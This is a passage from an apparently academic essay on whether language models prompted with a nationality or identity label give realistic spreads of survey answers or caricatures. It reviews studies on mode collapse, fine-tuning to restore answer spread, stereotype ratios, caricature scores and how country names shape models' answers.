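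Raising the temperature fails in practice for GPT-4o because its probabilities are too uneven. For the 70/30 prompt, Jang and colleagues found a gap of 14.75 between the natural logarithms of the top two probabilities, which makes A about 2.5 million times as probable as B. A temperature of about 17 would bring the ratio to 7 to 3. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting B would still appear only about once in 1,600 calls.

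Removing the limit would not solve the problem, because different prompts need different temperatures. The 50/30/20 prompt would need a temperature of about 7 to restore the ratio of the top two answers, and a prompt with five unequal options would need at least 56. Such high temperatures also raise the probability of every other piece of text in the model's vocabulary, so most replies would be nonsense.

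The wide range of temperatures also suggests that typicality bias is not a complete explanation. If the base model had matched every target, one value of γ should have accounted for all three prompts. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-4o's base model may not have matched the targets.

Modest changes in temperature make little difference on real survey questions. In a subset of 13 Pew questions, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 only reduced the average distance from the human answers from 0.479 to 0.463.

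### Describing the shares and varying the prompt

GPT-4o did much better when Jang and colleagues asked it directly for the share of people choosing each answer, with one call per question and no personas. Over the 100 Pew questions, the average distance from the real shares was 0.22. When they instead gave GPT-4o 100 personas, took one answer from each and pooled the results, the distance was 0.46. Drawing the personas from the people who had actually answered each question did not help (0.48).

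This suggests that much of the error in the pooled answers did not come from a lack of information about American opinion. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions were closer to the truth than the pooled answers were, with a distance of 0.34 against 0.49. The descriptions were still far from perfect, since a distance of 0.22 puts more than a fifth of the population on the wrong option. The test also covered only the United States, about which English-language training text is plentiful.

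The difference was even larger in the tests with stated probabilities. Across five targets, descriptions were off by 0.03 on average and single draws by 0.52. But these prompts gave the model the right numbers to copy, which the Pew prompts did not, so the larger difference is weaker evidence than it looks.

Asking for 20 draws in one reply also produced nearly the right proportions, but the draws weren't random. The items came in almost the same order in every list, so the model was following a pattern with the right counts. When the list had only one item, the collapse returned in full.

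A description doesn't help someone who needs a separate answer from each simulated person. For such cases, Jang and colleagues vary the prompt between calls by shuffling the options, rewording the question and moving the persona within the prompt, for 36 combinations in all. This reduced the distance on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36 without any extra calls. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect.

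Shuffling the answer options seems to do more than add random noise. Almost any added variety would bring a collapsed model closer to the human shares, but random noise should also blur the differences between groups, and shuffling made those differences more accurate. The correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68. In two open models, each model's pooled answers also moved toward the shares it gave when asked to describe them, and ended up closer to those than to an even split. A real person's view shouldn't depend on the order of the options, and Jang and colleagues don't explain why changing the order has this effect on models.

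### Training that restores the spread

Cao and colleagues tested almost directly whether a model can be trained to give a realistic range of answers when the prompt names only a country. Such training could not work if the label itself forced a single answer. They took 150 questions from the World Values Survey and the shares of people who gave each answer in 46 countries. They trained seven models to match those shares by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the human and model distributions, using prompts that described the respondent only by country. They then tested the models on countries and questions that were not in the training data.

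The assistant version of Llama-3-8B improved on every test, as the table shows.

| Test for Llama-3-8B assistant | Similarity before training | Similarity after training |
|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 |

The models did worse on new questions than on new countries. On new questions, they also became much worse at picking the most common answer in African countries, especially Egypt and Tunisia.

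About four fifths of the improvement came from learning how people in general spread their answers over such questions, and the rest depended on the country label. Over all the tests, the assistant's average rose from 0.613 to 0.823 when the prompt named the right country, and to 0.786 when it named a random one. All the models, with or without this training, also made predictions that differed less between countries than the real answers did.

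These results are strong evidence that naming only a country does not force a model to give a single stereotyped answer. Given only a country's name, the trained models assigned substantial probability to several answers, in proportions much closer to the real ones than before training. The results do not show that the models learned what is distinctive about each country.

Similar training also works for groups within one country. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four models on about 70,000 sets of figures from American surveys, each giving the share of a group that chose each answer. A typical prompt named one trait, such as living in the South. They measured error by how far the models' answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones. Training reduced this error by 32 to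 46 percent compared with the best prompting methods.

Suh and colleagues also estimated the lowest achievable error by comparing random samples of the same human respondents with each other. On questions about topics absent from the training data, this minimum was 0.031. The trained models had errors of 0.094 to 0.106, about three times that minimum. Before training, the smallest model's error was 0.173 with its best prompt, hardly better than the 0.178 from giving every option an equal share. The gains carried over to another organisation's survey, where errors were 0.096 to 0.121.

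Neither study separates errors in the spread of answers from other errors. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) do this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* by measuring how often two answers to the same prompt agree. They divide the model's agreement rate by the human rate, so a ratio above 1 means too little variety and below 1 too much. They tested four assistant models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on two American surveys and the World Values Survey. The prompts described people by several traits, including age, sex and education.

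Before any further training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, with the highest values on the World Values Survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1 on all three surveys. Post-training therefore does not always leave a model with too little variety, even on opinion questions.

On programming tasks, two of the four models wrote solutions that varied more than human programmers' solutions, with ratios of 0.74 and 0.84. The comparison excluded programs with invalid syntax, which made up most of what those two models wrote.

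Skobelev and colleagues then trained the models with ordinary cross-entropy on individual people's survey answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10 percent of 1 for every model on every survey. Smaller datasets could move the ratio away from 1. On one American survey, Qwen3.5-2B went from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered.

Training on a small dataset can produce too little variety even if the errors cancel out on average. Suppose the true shares of three answers are 55, 30 and 15 percent, and two training runs on different small samples give 65/20/15 and 45/40/15. These average to the true shares. But two randomly chosen answers match 41.5 percent of the time in the population, compared with 48.5 percent in the first run and 38.5 percent in the second, an average of 43.5 percent across the runs. A model that starts out too varied may stay that way, since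 a little training may not be enough to concentrate its answers.

More data helps because the difference between the model's and the population's agreement rates cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their answer distributions. As cross-entropy approaches its minimum, the model's agreement rate must approach the population's. The rates can match even when the shares of each answer are wrong, since 15/30/55 and 55/30/15 have the same agreement rate. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also compared the shares, and found that training on all the data reduced the typical total variation distance from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11.

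The results largely held for respondents left out of the training data. But training and testing used the same questions and countries, so the study does not show that the restored spread of answers would carry over to new questions or countries.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked models to rate from 1 to 10 how important God is in the life of a person of a given country, sex, age and education. For American men aged 30 to 49 with medium education, the Polish model Bielik-11B answered 5 in 90 percent of its responses. Of the real men in that group, 37 percent answered 10.

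Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik on other survey questions, using answers from the five groups it had represented worst. Its error on the God question fell for all five groups, a reduction they put at 16.8 percent. But the training moved some of the error from older Americans, who had been the worst-represented groups, to older Chinese people, who were the worst-represented afterwards.

Other researchers have tried to correct how models sample. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a small assistant model that gave heads a probability of 0.678 for a coin that should land heads once in 200 tosses, so a model can also ignore a stated probability by giving a rare outcome far too much weight. The best fix without training removed only 19 percent of the error.

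Arabi and colleagues instead changed the reward. They collected a group of replies to the same prompt and rewarded each reply by twice the difference between its answer's target share and that answer's share among the other replies. If the target is 70/30 and nearly all the replies are A, each A gets a reward of about −0.6 and each B about +0.6, so training makes B more likely. Once the shares match the target, neither answer has an advantage. For the coin, the probability of heads fell to 0.041. On kinds of distribution not used in training, the typical error was still 0.38 after allowing for chance.

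This method needs a target distribution in the prompt, so it cannot supply knowledge about a country that the model lacks. Someone who already has the share for each answer, either from a survey or from asking the model for the distribution, can also draw answers with an ordinary random number generator.

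## How a typical answer differs from a caricature

According to step 3 of the argument, a typical voice for a whole people is a caricature. Whether an answer is typical depends only on how many people in the country give it. A caricature exaggerates what sets the country apart, so identifying one also requires knowing how people answer elsewhere.

Suppose 55 percent of a country's people give answer A, 30 percent give B and 15 percent give C, while the figures for the rest of the world are 60, 37 and 3 percent. The modal answer in the country is A, although A is slightly less common there than elsewhere. The distinctive answer is C, which is five times as common in the country as outside it, even though 85 percent of its people answer something else. A model that always answers A omits the answers of 45 percent of the country's people, but nobody could recognise the country from its replies.

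### Stereotypes as ratios

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, built a mathematical model of how people come to expect C. It starts from an idea of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who held that an attribute represents a group in people's minds when it is much more frequent there than in some comparison group. For a type *t*, a group *G* and a comparison group −*G*, the model defines representativeness as

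R(*t*) = P(*t* | *G*) / P(*t* | −*G*).

Types that are much more common in one group than elsewhere come to mind easily, so people overestimate their share of the group. For example, Americans think of Floridians as elderly because the over-65s are the age group in which Florida differs most from the rest of the country. Only about 17 percent of Floridians are that old, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44. People also picture the Irish as having red hair, though only about 10 percent do.

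In one version of the model, the believed share of each type is proportional to P(*t* | *G*) × R(*t*)^θ, where θ is the strength of the distortion. At θ = 0, beliefs are accurate. The table applies this formula to the example with θ = 1 and compares the result with sharpening, in which post-training raises every probability to a power.

| | A | B | C | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
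| Real shares elsewhere | 60% | 37% | 3% | 50.2% |
| Real shares in the country | 55% | 30% | 15% | 58.5% |
| Ratio of country to elsewhere | 0.92 | 0.81 | 5.00 | |
| Country, sharpened with a power of 3 | 85% | 14% | 2% | 26.6% |
| Country, stereotyped with θ = 1 | 34% | 16% | 50% | 60.9% |

Sharpening favours A and removes most of the variety, while stereotyping favours C and here leaves slightly more variety than the country really has. Bordalo and colleagues prove that when a group has more extreme members than the comparison group, stereotyping makes people overestimate the group's spread. They suggest that Americans may picture immigrants as either unskilled or very skilled, and forget the many in between. So the amount of variety in a set of answers doesn't by itself show whether they are a caricature.

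A language model can have both faults. If its training texts had taught it the stereotyped shares, sharpening them with a power of 3 in post-training would raise C, the distinctive answer, from 50 to about 75 percent. C would already have been the most common answer because of the texts.

The evidence for the ratio account comes from experiments on people. In one experiment, 301 participants looked for 15 seconds at 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys in coloured T-shirts. In the control condition, each group had 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. In the other condition, the boys had blue shirts instead of green, so each group had a colour that the other lacked. The share of participants who remembered the rarer colour as the more common one was 35 percent in the control condition and 46 percent in the other, although the girls' shirts were the same in both. The effect went in the predicted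 direction in five of six samples with similar designs.

Bordalo and colleagues also analysed surveys in which Americans gave their own political views and guessed those of liberals and conservatives, or of the two main parties. People overestimated the gap between the two sides in 109 of 111 comparisons. On average, they overestimated it by 0.62 positions on six- or seven-point scales. Their beliefs resembled the real distribution with its least distinctive positions missing more than they resembled a single extreme figure.

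A group's stereotype depends as much on the comparison group as on the group itself. Bordalo and colleagues note that the Irish may seem red-haired next to other Europeans but Catholic next to the Scots. "Answer as a Japanese person" names no comparison group, so the ratio account predicts no particular answer until someone adds one to the prompt. The template from Abels and colleagues includes one by asking for views unlike those of another country.

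### When the typical answer is also the distinctive one

Step 3 is right about some questions. If 64 percent of people in one country answer yes and 36 percent in another do, yes is both the most common answer in the first country and its most distinctive one. A model that always gives each country's majority answer turns a real gap of 28 points into a gap of 100. More generally, Bordalo and colleagues prove that when two groups rank the answers in opposite orders, each group's most common answer also has the highest ratio of that group's share to the other's.

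When two groups rank the answers in the same order, their most common answer cannot be the most distinctive answer in both, unless the groups are identical. A group's most distinctive answer has a ratio above 1, and an answer's ratio in one group is the inverse of its ratio in the other, so no answer can have a ratio above 1 in both. In the example, A is the most common answer in both groups, but the most distinctive answer is C in the country and B in the rest of the world.

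If most people in two countries would answer A, a model that always answers A for both makes their people sound the same. Giving one typical answer per country can therefore exaggerate the difference between two countries on one question and erase it on another, and the length of the prompt does not affect which happens. Fischer and Schwartz found broad consensus on values across countries, so shared majorities may well be common on questions about values.

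In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. The most common member isn't necessarily the best example. Chickens outnumber every other kind of bird, but few people picture one when they hear the word "bird". Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found that the best examples, or prototypes, tend to share many features with other members of their category and few with members of neighbouring categories.

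A prototype in this sense is partly typical and partly distinctive, so a language model that returned the prototype of a nationality would fall somewhere between always answering A and always answering C. Bordalo and colleagues extend their model in a similar way, so that people also recall a type more easily if it is common.

### Measuring caricature in written replies

Cheng and colleagues developed a test for caricature in longer texts, which have no answer options to count. They define a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates the features people can identify its subject by. A portrayal that gets everything wrong is not a caricature, because nobody could identify the subject from it.

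The test uses three sets of 100 texts from the same model. For the target texts, the prompt names a group and a topic, as in "A nonbinary person posted the following comment on cars to an online forum". For the topic-only texts, the prompt keeps the topic but uses "a person" in place of the group. For the persona-only texts, it names the group but no topic. The last two sets show what the model writes by default about the topic and about the group.

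Next, the researchers check for individuation, or whether the label made a recognisable difference. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier learns from 80 percent of the target and topic-only texts, then sorts the rest. If it does no better than chance, the target texts cannot be caricatures.

Groups do disagree about some things, so a recognisable difference may be legitimate. The last step therefore measures exaggeration. The researchers find the words that are significantly more frequent in the persona-only texts than in the topic-only texts, and vice versa. For a Hispanic person writing about relationships, the persona words included "heritage", "proud" and "traditions", and the topic words included "partner" and "advice". The researchers represent each word by the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. They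 then subtract the average of the topic words from the average of the persona words to get a direction called the persona-topic axis.

Let *s* be the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and this axis, which is higher the more the texts lean toward the persona. The exaggeration score is

(*s*(target) − *s*(topic-only)) / (*s*(persona-only) − *s*(topic-only)).

A score of 0 means the target texts lean no further toward the persona than texts by an unspecified person (topic-only texts). A score of 1 means they lean as far toward it as texts with no topic (persona-only texts). If *s* is −0.1 for the topic-only texts, 0.3 for the persona-only texts and 0.1 for the target texts, the score is 0.5.

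Cheng and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. The classifier recognised every persona at better than chance. In an interview setting, its accuracy was above 95 percent for all of them, so the personas differed in their exaggeration scores. In the forum setting, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas scored highest. When the topic was reading guitar music, a simulated nonbinary person described an empowering journey beyond the limits of gender, while a simulated man recommended a helpful step-by-step guide.

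The most important result for step 3 is that the exaggeration score fell as the topic became more specific. Cheng and colleagues wrote prompts about health at five levels of detail, from the single word "health" to full questions, such as what had helped a person's mental health most in a very dark time. The description of the speaker was equally thin at every level, so its thinness cannot explain the drop. A defender of the argument could plausibly reply that a detailed question leaves less room to talk about identity, but then the amount of caricature depends on the question as well as on how little the prompt says about the speaker.

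The score only compares the model's answers with each other, so it doesn't show whether real nonbinary people would mention gender just as often. It also misses stereotypes that do not grow stronger on a given topic. For example, with no topic in the prompt, GPT-4's simulated women wrote about vacuum cleaners, but the "woman" persona still had a low caricature score.

The personas covered age, politics, gender, and race or ethnicity, mostly in the categories of American surveys. None was a nationality or a religion, though "Middle-Eastern person" came close. How much caricature a bare label produces can vary with the topic, but the size of this effect could be quite different for "Japanese" or "Muslim".

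### Members' own words and outsiders' imitations

Wang and colleagues supplied the human comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. They recruited 3,200 participants for 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, including combinations such as Black women. For each identity, 100 members answered questions in their own words and 100 non-members answered as they imagined a member would. In July and August 2023, four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models) answered each question 100 times as a member.

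The researchers compared the texts using six measures of similarity for each of the four models, giving 24 comparisons per question. When the models were asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America today, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. The political questions had 48 comparisons per identity, as the table shows.

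| Identity | Political comparisons, out of 48, in which the models were closer to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Nonbinary person | 32 |
| Person with impaired vision | 27 |
| Generation Z | 27 |
| Woman | 26 |
| White person | 15 |

The six measures overlap, so the 24 or 48 tests are not independent. In many cases members and outsiders also did not differ significantly, so it matters little in those cases which group a model is closer to. The models showed no clear tendency to sound like outsiders when judging whether messages were offensive or when rewording complaints more positively.

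Some replies are plainly caricatures. One model, asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, began by writing that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". The disability has almost nothing to do with the question, but it was the only detail about the speaker in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues suspect that models imitate outsiders most when outsiders wrote most of the text that names the group. White Americans, for instance, seldom mention that they are White, though other people may well mention it. This would explain why the labels led to such different results even though they were equally short.

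In separate measurements, the models' answers varied less than those of the group's members on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, a hundred replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. When answering as nonbinary people, the models often described how others ignored their pronouns. One human participant reported using both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who counts as nonbinary.

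Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its wording as varied as that of the human answers, but only because the text had become incoherent. Its answers still varied less in meaning than the human ones.

Sameness and exaggeration do not always go together. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 short texts about Americans of four ethnic groups. Texts about African Americans resembled one another more than texts about White Americans did, by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans.

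In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, however, the Asian persona had a relatively low caricature score. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast only suggests that texts can be very alike without dwelling on the group's identity. Lee and colleagues' prompts gave equally little information about every group, so the short descriptions cannot explain why the texts about White Americans were more varied. Lee and colleagues had no human texts for comparison, so their study cannot show how varied the texts about each group should have been.

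Wang and colleagues got only a partial improvement by replacing labels with names. They tried two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Names typical of Black Americans helped, except when Llama-2 simulated Black men, but the replies still differed from what Black participants wrote. Names typical of White Americans helped less.

The comparison also changed the instruction, from "speak from the perspective of" a group member in the label prompts to "speak exactly like" the named person in the name prompts. In a separate check on one identity, such rewording made little difference except with GPT-3.5, so the names probably account for most of the improvement. They improved the replies while keeping the prompt short. A name may indicate a good deal about a person's likely background, but it states no age, occupation or opinion.

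### National stereotypes without a kernel of truth

Beliefs about national character often have no real difference behind them, although the ratio account implies that stereotypes usually exaggerate one. *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues, 2005) compared such beliefs with personality tests of real individuals. To measure the beliefs, 3,989 people, most of them students, rated the typical member of their own culture on 30 personality traits. For the personality tests, 25,732 people described themselves, and observers provided 11,479 descriptions of another person.

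A culture's reputation for a trait was typically almost unrelated to its score on that trait, with a median of 0.04 across 70 correlations between the two. Agreement between the believed and observed profiles of a single culture ranged from −0.57 in England to 0.40 in Poland, with a median of zero.

Individual raters agreed only weakly with each other, but averages over about 80 raters were very stable, so each culture had a shared belief about itself. These beliefs differed between cultures far more than ratings of real people did. As rated by their own compatriots, the typical German-speaking Swiss was 28 points more conscientious than the typical Indonesian, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. When observers rated real people, no two cultures differed by more than 8 points.

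Canadians and Americans had similar measured personalities (agreement of 0.66) but nearly opposite beliefs about themselves (−0.53). The review *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* describes the same pattern in Italy. Northerners and southerners both believe that southerners are warmer and northerners more organised, but personality ratings of real people show no such difference.

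The tests could miss real differences if people judge themselves and their acquaintances by local standards. A Swiss person who is punctual by world standards, for example, may seem ordinary in Zurich. Terracciano and colleagues reply that average test scores vary between cultures in a consistent way, which would not happen if local standards had cancelled the differences out. In *Personality traits across countries*, Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017) also found support for their hypothesis that countries differ little in personality. They examined 130,602 people in 22 countries, but used an online survey in English. These findings don't show that beliefs about national opinion are equally unfounded, because opinions may differ more between countries than personality does.

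The raters in the 49 cultures were describing their own people, so even texts by members of a nation can mislead a language model if they describe what the nation is like. A Canadian who writes that Canadians are agreeable is repeating a shared belief, but the same person's complaint about a neighbour is evidence of how one Canadian behaves.

Even ordinary posts may match a national stereotype. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* compares Canadian and American tweets and reports that the stereotype of each nation resembles the way its people write. If Canadians write more agreeably than Americans without being more agreeable, a model could learn the stereotype from Canadians who never mention their country.

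Durmus and colleagues' Russian example also seems to lack a kernel of truth, at least when Russians are compared with Americans. Respondents in the two countries chose "unacceptable" about equally often, so the ratio for that answer is close to 1 and there is almost no difference for a stereotype to exaggerate. The ratio account could explain the model's answer only if the implied comparison was with more permissive countries. Otherwise, the model attributed to Russians a difference that did not exist.

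### The person who is typical in everything

Answering as one typical person causes its own distortion, even if each answer is the most common one in the country. Suppose a survey has ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, and 60 percent of people give the majority answer to each. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen person on six questions, on average. But only about one person in 165 (0.6¹⁰) gives the majority answer all ten times, while about two thirds of people give it five, six or seven times.

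The model's respondent gives a typical answer to every question, but very few real people would give that whole combination of answers. In a simulated survey, every respondent would give the same combination.

Real opinions are usually related, and the effect depends on how. If the same 60 percent gave the majority answer to every question, the typical person would be common. With other patterns, that person may not exist at all. Suppose a third of a country answers yes, yes, no to three questions, another third answers yes, no, yes, and the rest answer no, yes, yes. Two thirds then say yes to each question, but nobody says yes to all three.

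In the classic human case, Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, looked for people of average build among 4,063 United States Air Force personnel, using ten common body measurements. *A contemporary investigation into anthropometric dimensions and applications for design* recounts that none of them was average on all ten.

A short calculation makes this less surprising. If "average" meant the middle 30 percent on each of the ten measurements, and the measurements were unrelated, the expected number of average people among the 4,063 would be 4,063 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.02. Body measurements are related, since tall people tend to have long arms, so the true expected number must be higher, but Daniels still found nobody who was average on all ten.

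A person who is typical in everything is not a caricature in the sense of step 3. If two countries have the same majority answer to all ten questions, their typical people are identical, so there is no national difference to exaggerate. The simulated person is instead unrealistic because they are too consistently typical. Luther and Brown request such a person when they prompt for "an average person from Japan", and a model that followed the prompt perfectly would describe almost nobody in Japan.

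Drawing answers at random in the right proportions solves only part of the problem. In the country with three questions, a model that answers each one in a separate conversation would answer yes two thirds of the time, the correct rate. But it would answer yes to all three about 30 percent of the time (8 in 27), although no real person does. If it answers all three in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the prompt. A model that had accurately learned how people in the country answer would then answer no to the third question after two yeses. Its own answers would supply the missing facts about the speaker, so the user would not have to add anything to the label.

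## What a country name does to a model's survey answers

Wang tested what a country label contributes by running the same prompt with and without it and comparing both sets of answers with real survey responses. These came from the latest available round of the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. Two small assistant models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, answered 42 questions in place of 685 real respondents from each country. The questions covered topics such as trust in the police, happiness and immigration. The longest prompts gave 20 facts about the respondent, and other versions left out some or nearly all of them.

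For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers within each country and correlated the 30 averages with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means the simulated averages rise in step with the real ones, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives Qwen's median correlation across the 42 questions when the prompt told it to answer as the respondent.

| Basis of the estimate | Median correlation with real country averages |
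|---|---|
| Gender, age and year of birth | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, year of birth and country | 0.52 |
| Country alone | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |
| Real averages of neighbouring countries, with no language model | 0.55 |

The country's name accounted for the whole rise in correlation from −0.03 to 0.52. Adding more detail to the profile did not consistently improve the correlation, and facts about income and schooling made it slightly worse. Two identical runs typically differed by 0.06 on a question, so small gaps in the table mean little. Wang tried the three shortest prompts only on Qwen, but removing the country from a full profile had much the same effect on Llama as on Qwen.

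### The wrong country and the unlabelled scale

In another test, Wang gave every respondent a false country and left the rest of the profile unchanged. On the 29 questions whose scales run in the expected direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the true name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a false one. If the model had ignored the name, the correlation would have been the same with a false name as with none.

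The 0.40 for the prompt without a country may partly reflect the other facts in the profile, which hint at the country. A simple classifier could identify the country from those facts 29 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent by guessing.

Wang also compared the same answers with the averages of the falsely named country, and the correlation was hardly any higher than with the real country's. The false name therefore did not make the respondents answer convincingly like citizens of that country. The rest of the profile apparently still affected the answers when it conflicted with the name.

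On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries backwards. Its correlations ranged from −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, to 0.82, on trust in the police. Ten of those 11 questions used scales on which a higher number means less of what the question asks about, such as less agreement. Human respondents saw a card that explained the numbers, but the prompt gave the scale only as something like "Scale: 1-5".

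Wang repeated 22 of the questions with the two ends of the scale labeled in words. The country's name had made the ranking worse on questions with reversed scales, but with the labels it improved the ranking on 8 of the 10 such questions in the main comparison and on all the others. For full profiles, the median correlation on the 22 questions rose from 0.32 to 0.65. Qwen had evidently learned roughly which countries are more tolerant of gay people but misinterpreted the numbered scale. A researcher who saw only the numerical answers could easily have mistaken this error for a strange national stereotype.

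### Too little difference between countries, and within them

A correlation can be high even if the differences between countries are far too small. The standard deviation of Qwen's country averages was 0.22 of the real figure with the country label alone and 0.28 with full profiles. At the lower ratio, two countries whose real averages are 3 points apart on a ten-point scale would come out about 0.7 points apart. Qwen's averages therefore understate national differences rather than exaggerating them, as a caricature would.

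The answers also varied too little within countries. For full profiles, their standard deviation was 0.57 to 0.61 times the human one, depending on how Wang combined the questions. Part of this shortfall comes from the temperature of 0.7. If answers follow a bell curve, that setting multiplies their standard deviation by the square root of 0.7, or about 0.84, which would make even a calibrated model's answers somewhat too uniform but would not lower the ratio to 0.6.

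The variety in the simulated answers depended little on the people described. In a repeated run, 95 percent of the variance within countries was random variation between runs. Among people from the same country, the median correlation between a real person's answer and the simulated one was at most 0.03 for either model. An ordinary regression on five facts, including age and income, reached 0.21. With only the country in the prompt, all 685 simulated citizens of a country have the same description, so any variety must come from random sampling.

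The average of a country's neighbours ranked countries about as well as the model did when given only the country's name, and came much closer to the actual figures. Its typical error was 5.6 percent of the length of the scale, compared with 18 percent for Qwen with full profiles, and it was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. The comparison is a little unfair as a test of knowledge, because the neighbours' averages came from the same survey and the model had no such data in its prompt. But a researcher who already has the survey would do better to use the neighbours' average.

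### A fixed assumption or the best available clue

Wang concludes that the country name acts as a "country-level assumption", a single expectation that further detail does not change. The rival explanation is that country is the most useful fact in the prompt and the model is right to rely on it.

Wang's main evidence is that the correlation jumped when the country name appeared and did not keep rising as the profile grew. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a calibrated model could show the same pattern as a model with one fixed assumption per country. A calibrated model would get the national averages right from the country alone, and its predictions for fuller profiles would average out to the same figures. More detail can improve the country averages only if they were wrong to begin with.

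Wang also argues that a model weighing its clues properly would not get worse when given more good ones, yet Qwen got worse when the prompt added income and schooling. This is a real fault, and household income seems to cause most of it. But the prompt gave income as a rank within the respondent's own country, which provides almost no information about how countries differ. The household income question was also one of those that Qwen read backwards, so relying more on income could have pushed its answers further the wrong way. The fault may therefore lie in how the model handles income and number scales, and it is weak evidence about what the model associates with a country's name.

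The flattening of differences between countries is better evidence against the idea that the model uses the name soundly. An uncertain forecaster should understate differences somewhat. If estimates have a correlation of *r* with the truth, squared error is lowest when their spread is *r* times the true spread. With a correlation of 0.52, Qwen's averages should have had about half the real spread, but they had less than a quarter. They were also too high overall in every country, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria with full profiles.

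These results don't show where the ranking came from. A model might rank Finland high on trust because it learned from survey reports or because it learned from popular images of Scandinavia. Wang acknowledges that no experiment in the study separates calibrated knowledge from stereotypes. The results do show that the country name carries some correct information about national averages and that the model makes poor use of facts about individuals.

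### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Larger models also understate national differences. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in 10 situations, such as arguing at a party. The prompt named a society and asked for the average rating its respondents would give. The models did not have to play a single person, so the narrow answers that come from role play cannot explain why they understated the differences.

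For a typical scenario, the spread between societies in the models' estimates was only 43 to 49 percent of the spread in the survey. The average correlation across societies was low, between 0.23 and 0.33. Eriksson and colleagues first found this narrower spread in GPT-5, then preregistered the prediction that the other three models would show it too, and all three did.

The models were much better at judging which behaviours are acceptable within one society, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They overstated the differences between scenarios within a society, with ratings spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey's. So the small gaps between societies do not come from a general tendency to avoid the ends of a scale.

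By the rule for uncertain forecasters, the estimated gaps between societies were too large given the models' accuracy. GPT-5's average correlation of 0.27 would justify about 27 percent of the real spread, but its estimates had 49 percent. If GPT-5 put two societies one point apart on a scenario with those figures, they would really differ by about half a point in the predicted direction, on average. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over 150 scenarios, but it shows that a model can understate national differences overall and still be overconfident about the ones it reports.

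Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviours that people criticise as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers may discuss differences over these behaviours more openly, so they appear more often in training data. They call this provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

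When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States. The fourth model's ratings were closest to those it gave for Australia, then the United States. A model that starts from one default and moves only part of the way towards each country would make the countries look too alike, which would explain the flattening. Eriksson and colleagues leave the cause open. The models may lack knowledge about particular societies, or the prompts may fail to bring it out.

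The survey samples were not nationally representative, and about 70 percent of respondents were students. This probably matters little for the comparison between societies. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its estimates with the students' ratings, the correlation was 0.30, close to the 0.28 for the general prompt.

### Four wordings on the World Values Survey

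*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares different ways of mentioning a country in a prompt. The study tested Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 countries, using one of each country's survey languages. The models answered once under each of four prompts, all in the local language. The first mentioned no country, the second said the user was from the country, the third told the model to answer as if it were from there, and the fourth asked how someone from there would answer.

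The researchers measured the distance between each answer and the full range of answers in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared each prompt's distance with that of the same question asked in English with no country named. Positive numbers in the table mean the prompt brought the model closer to the country's answers.

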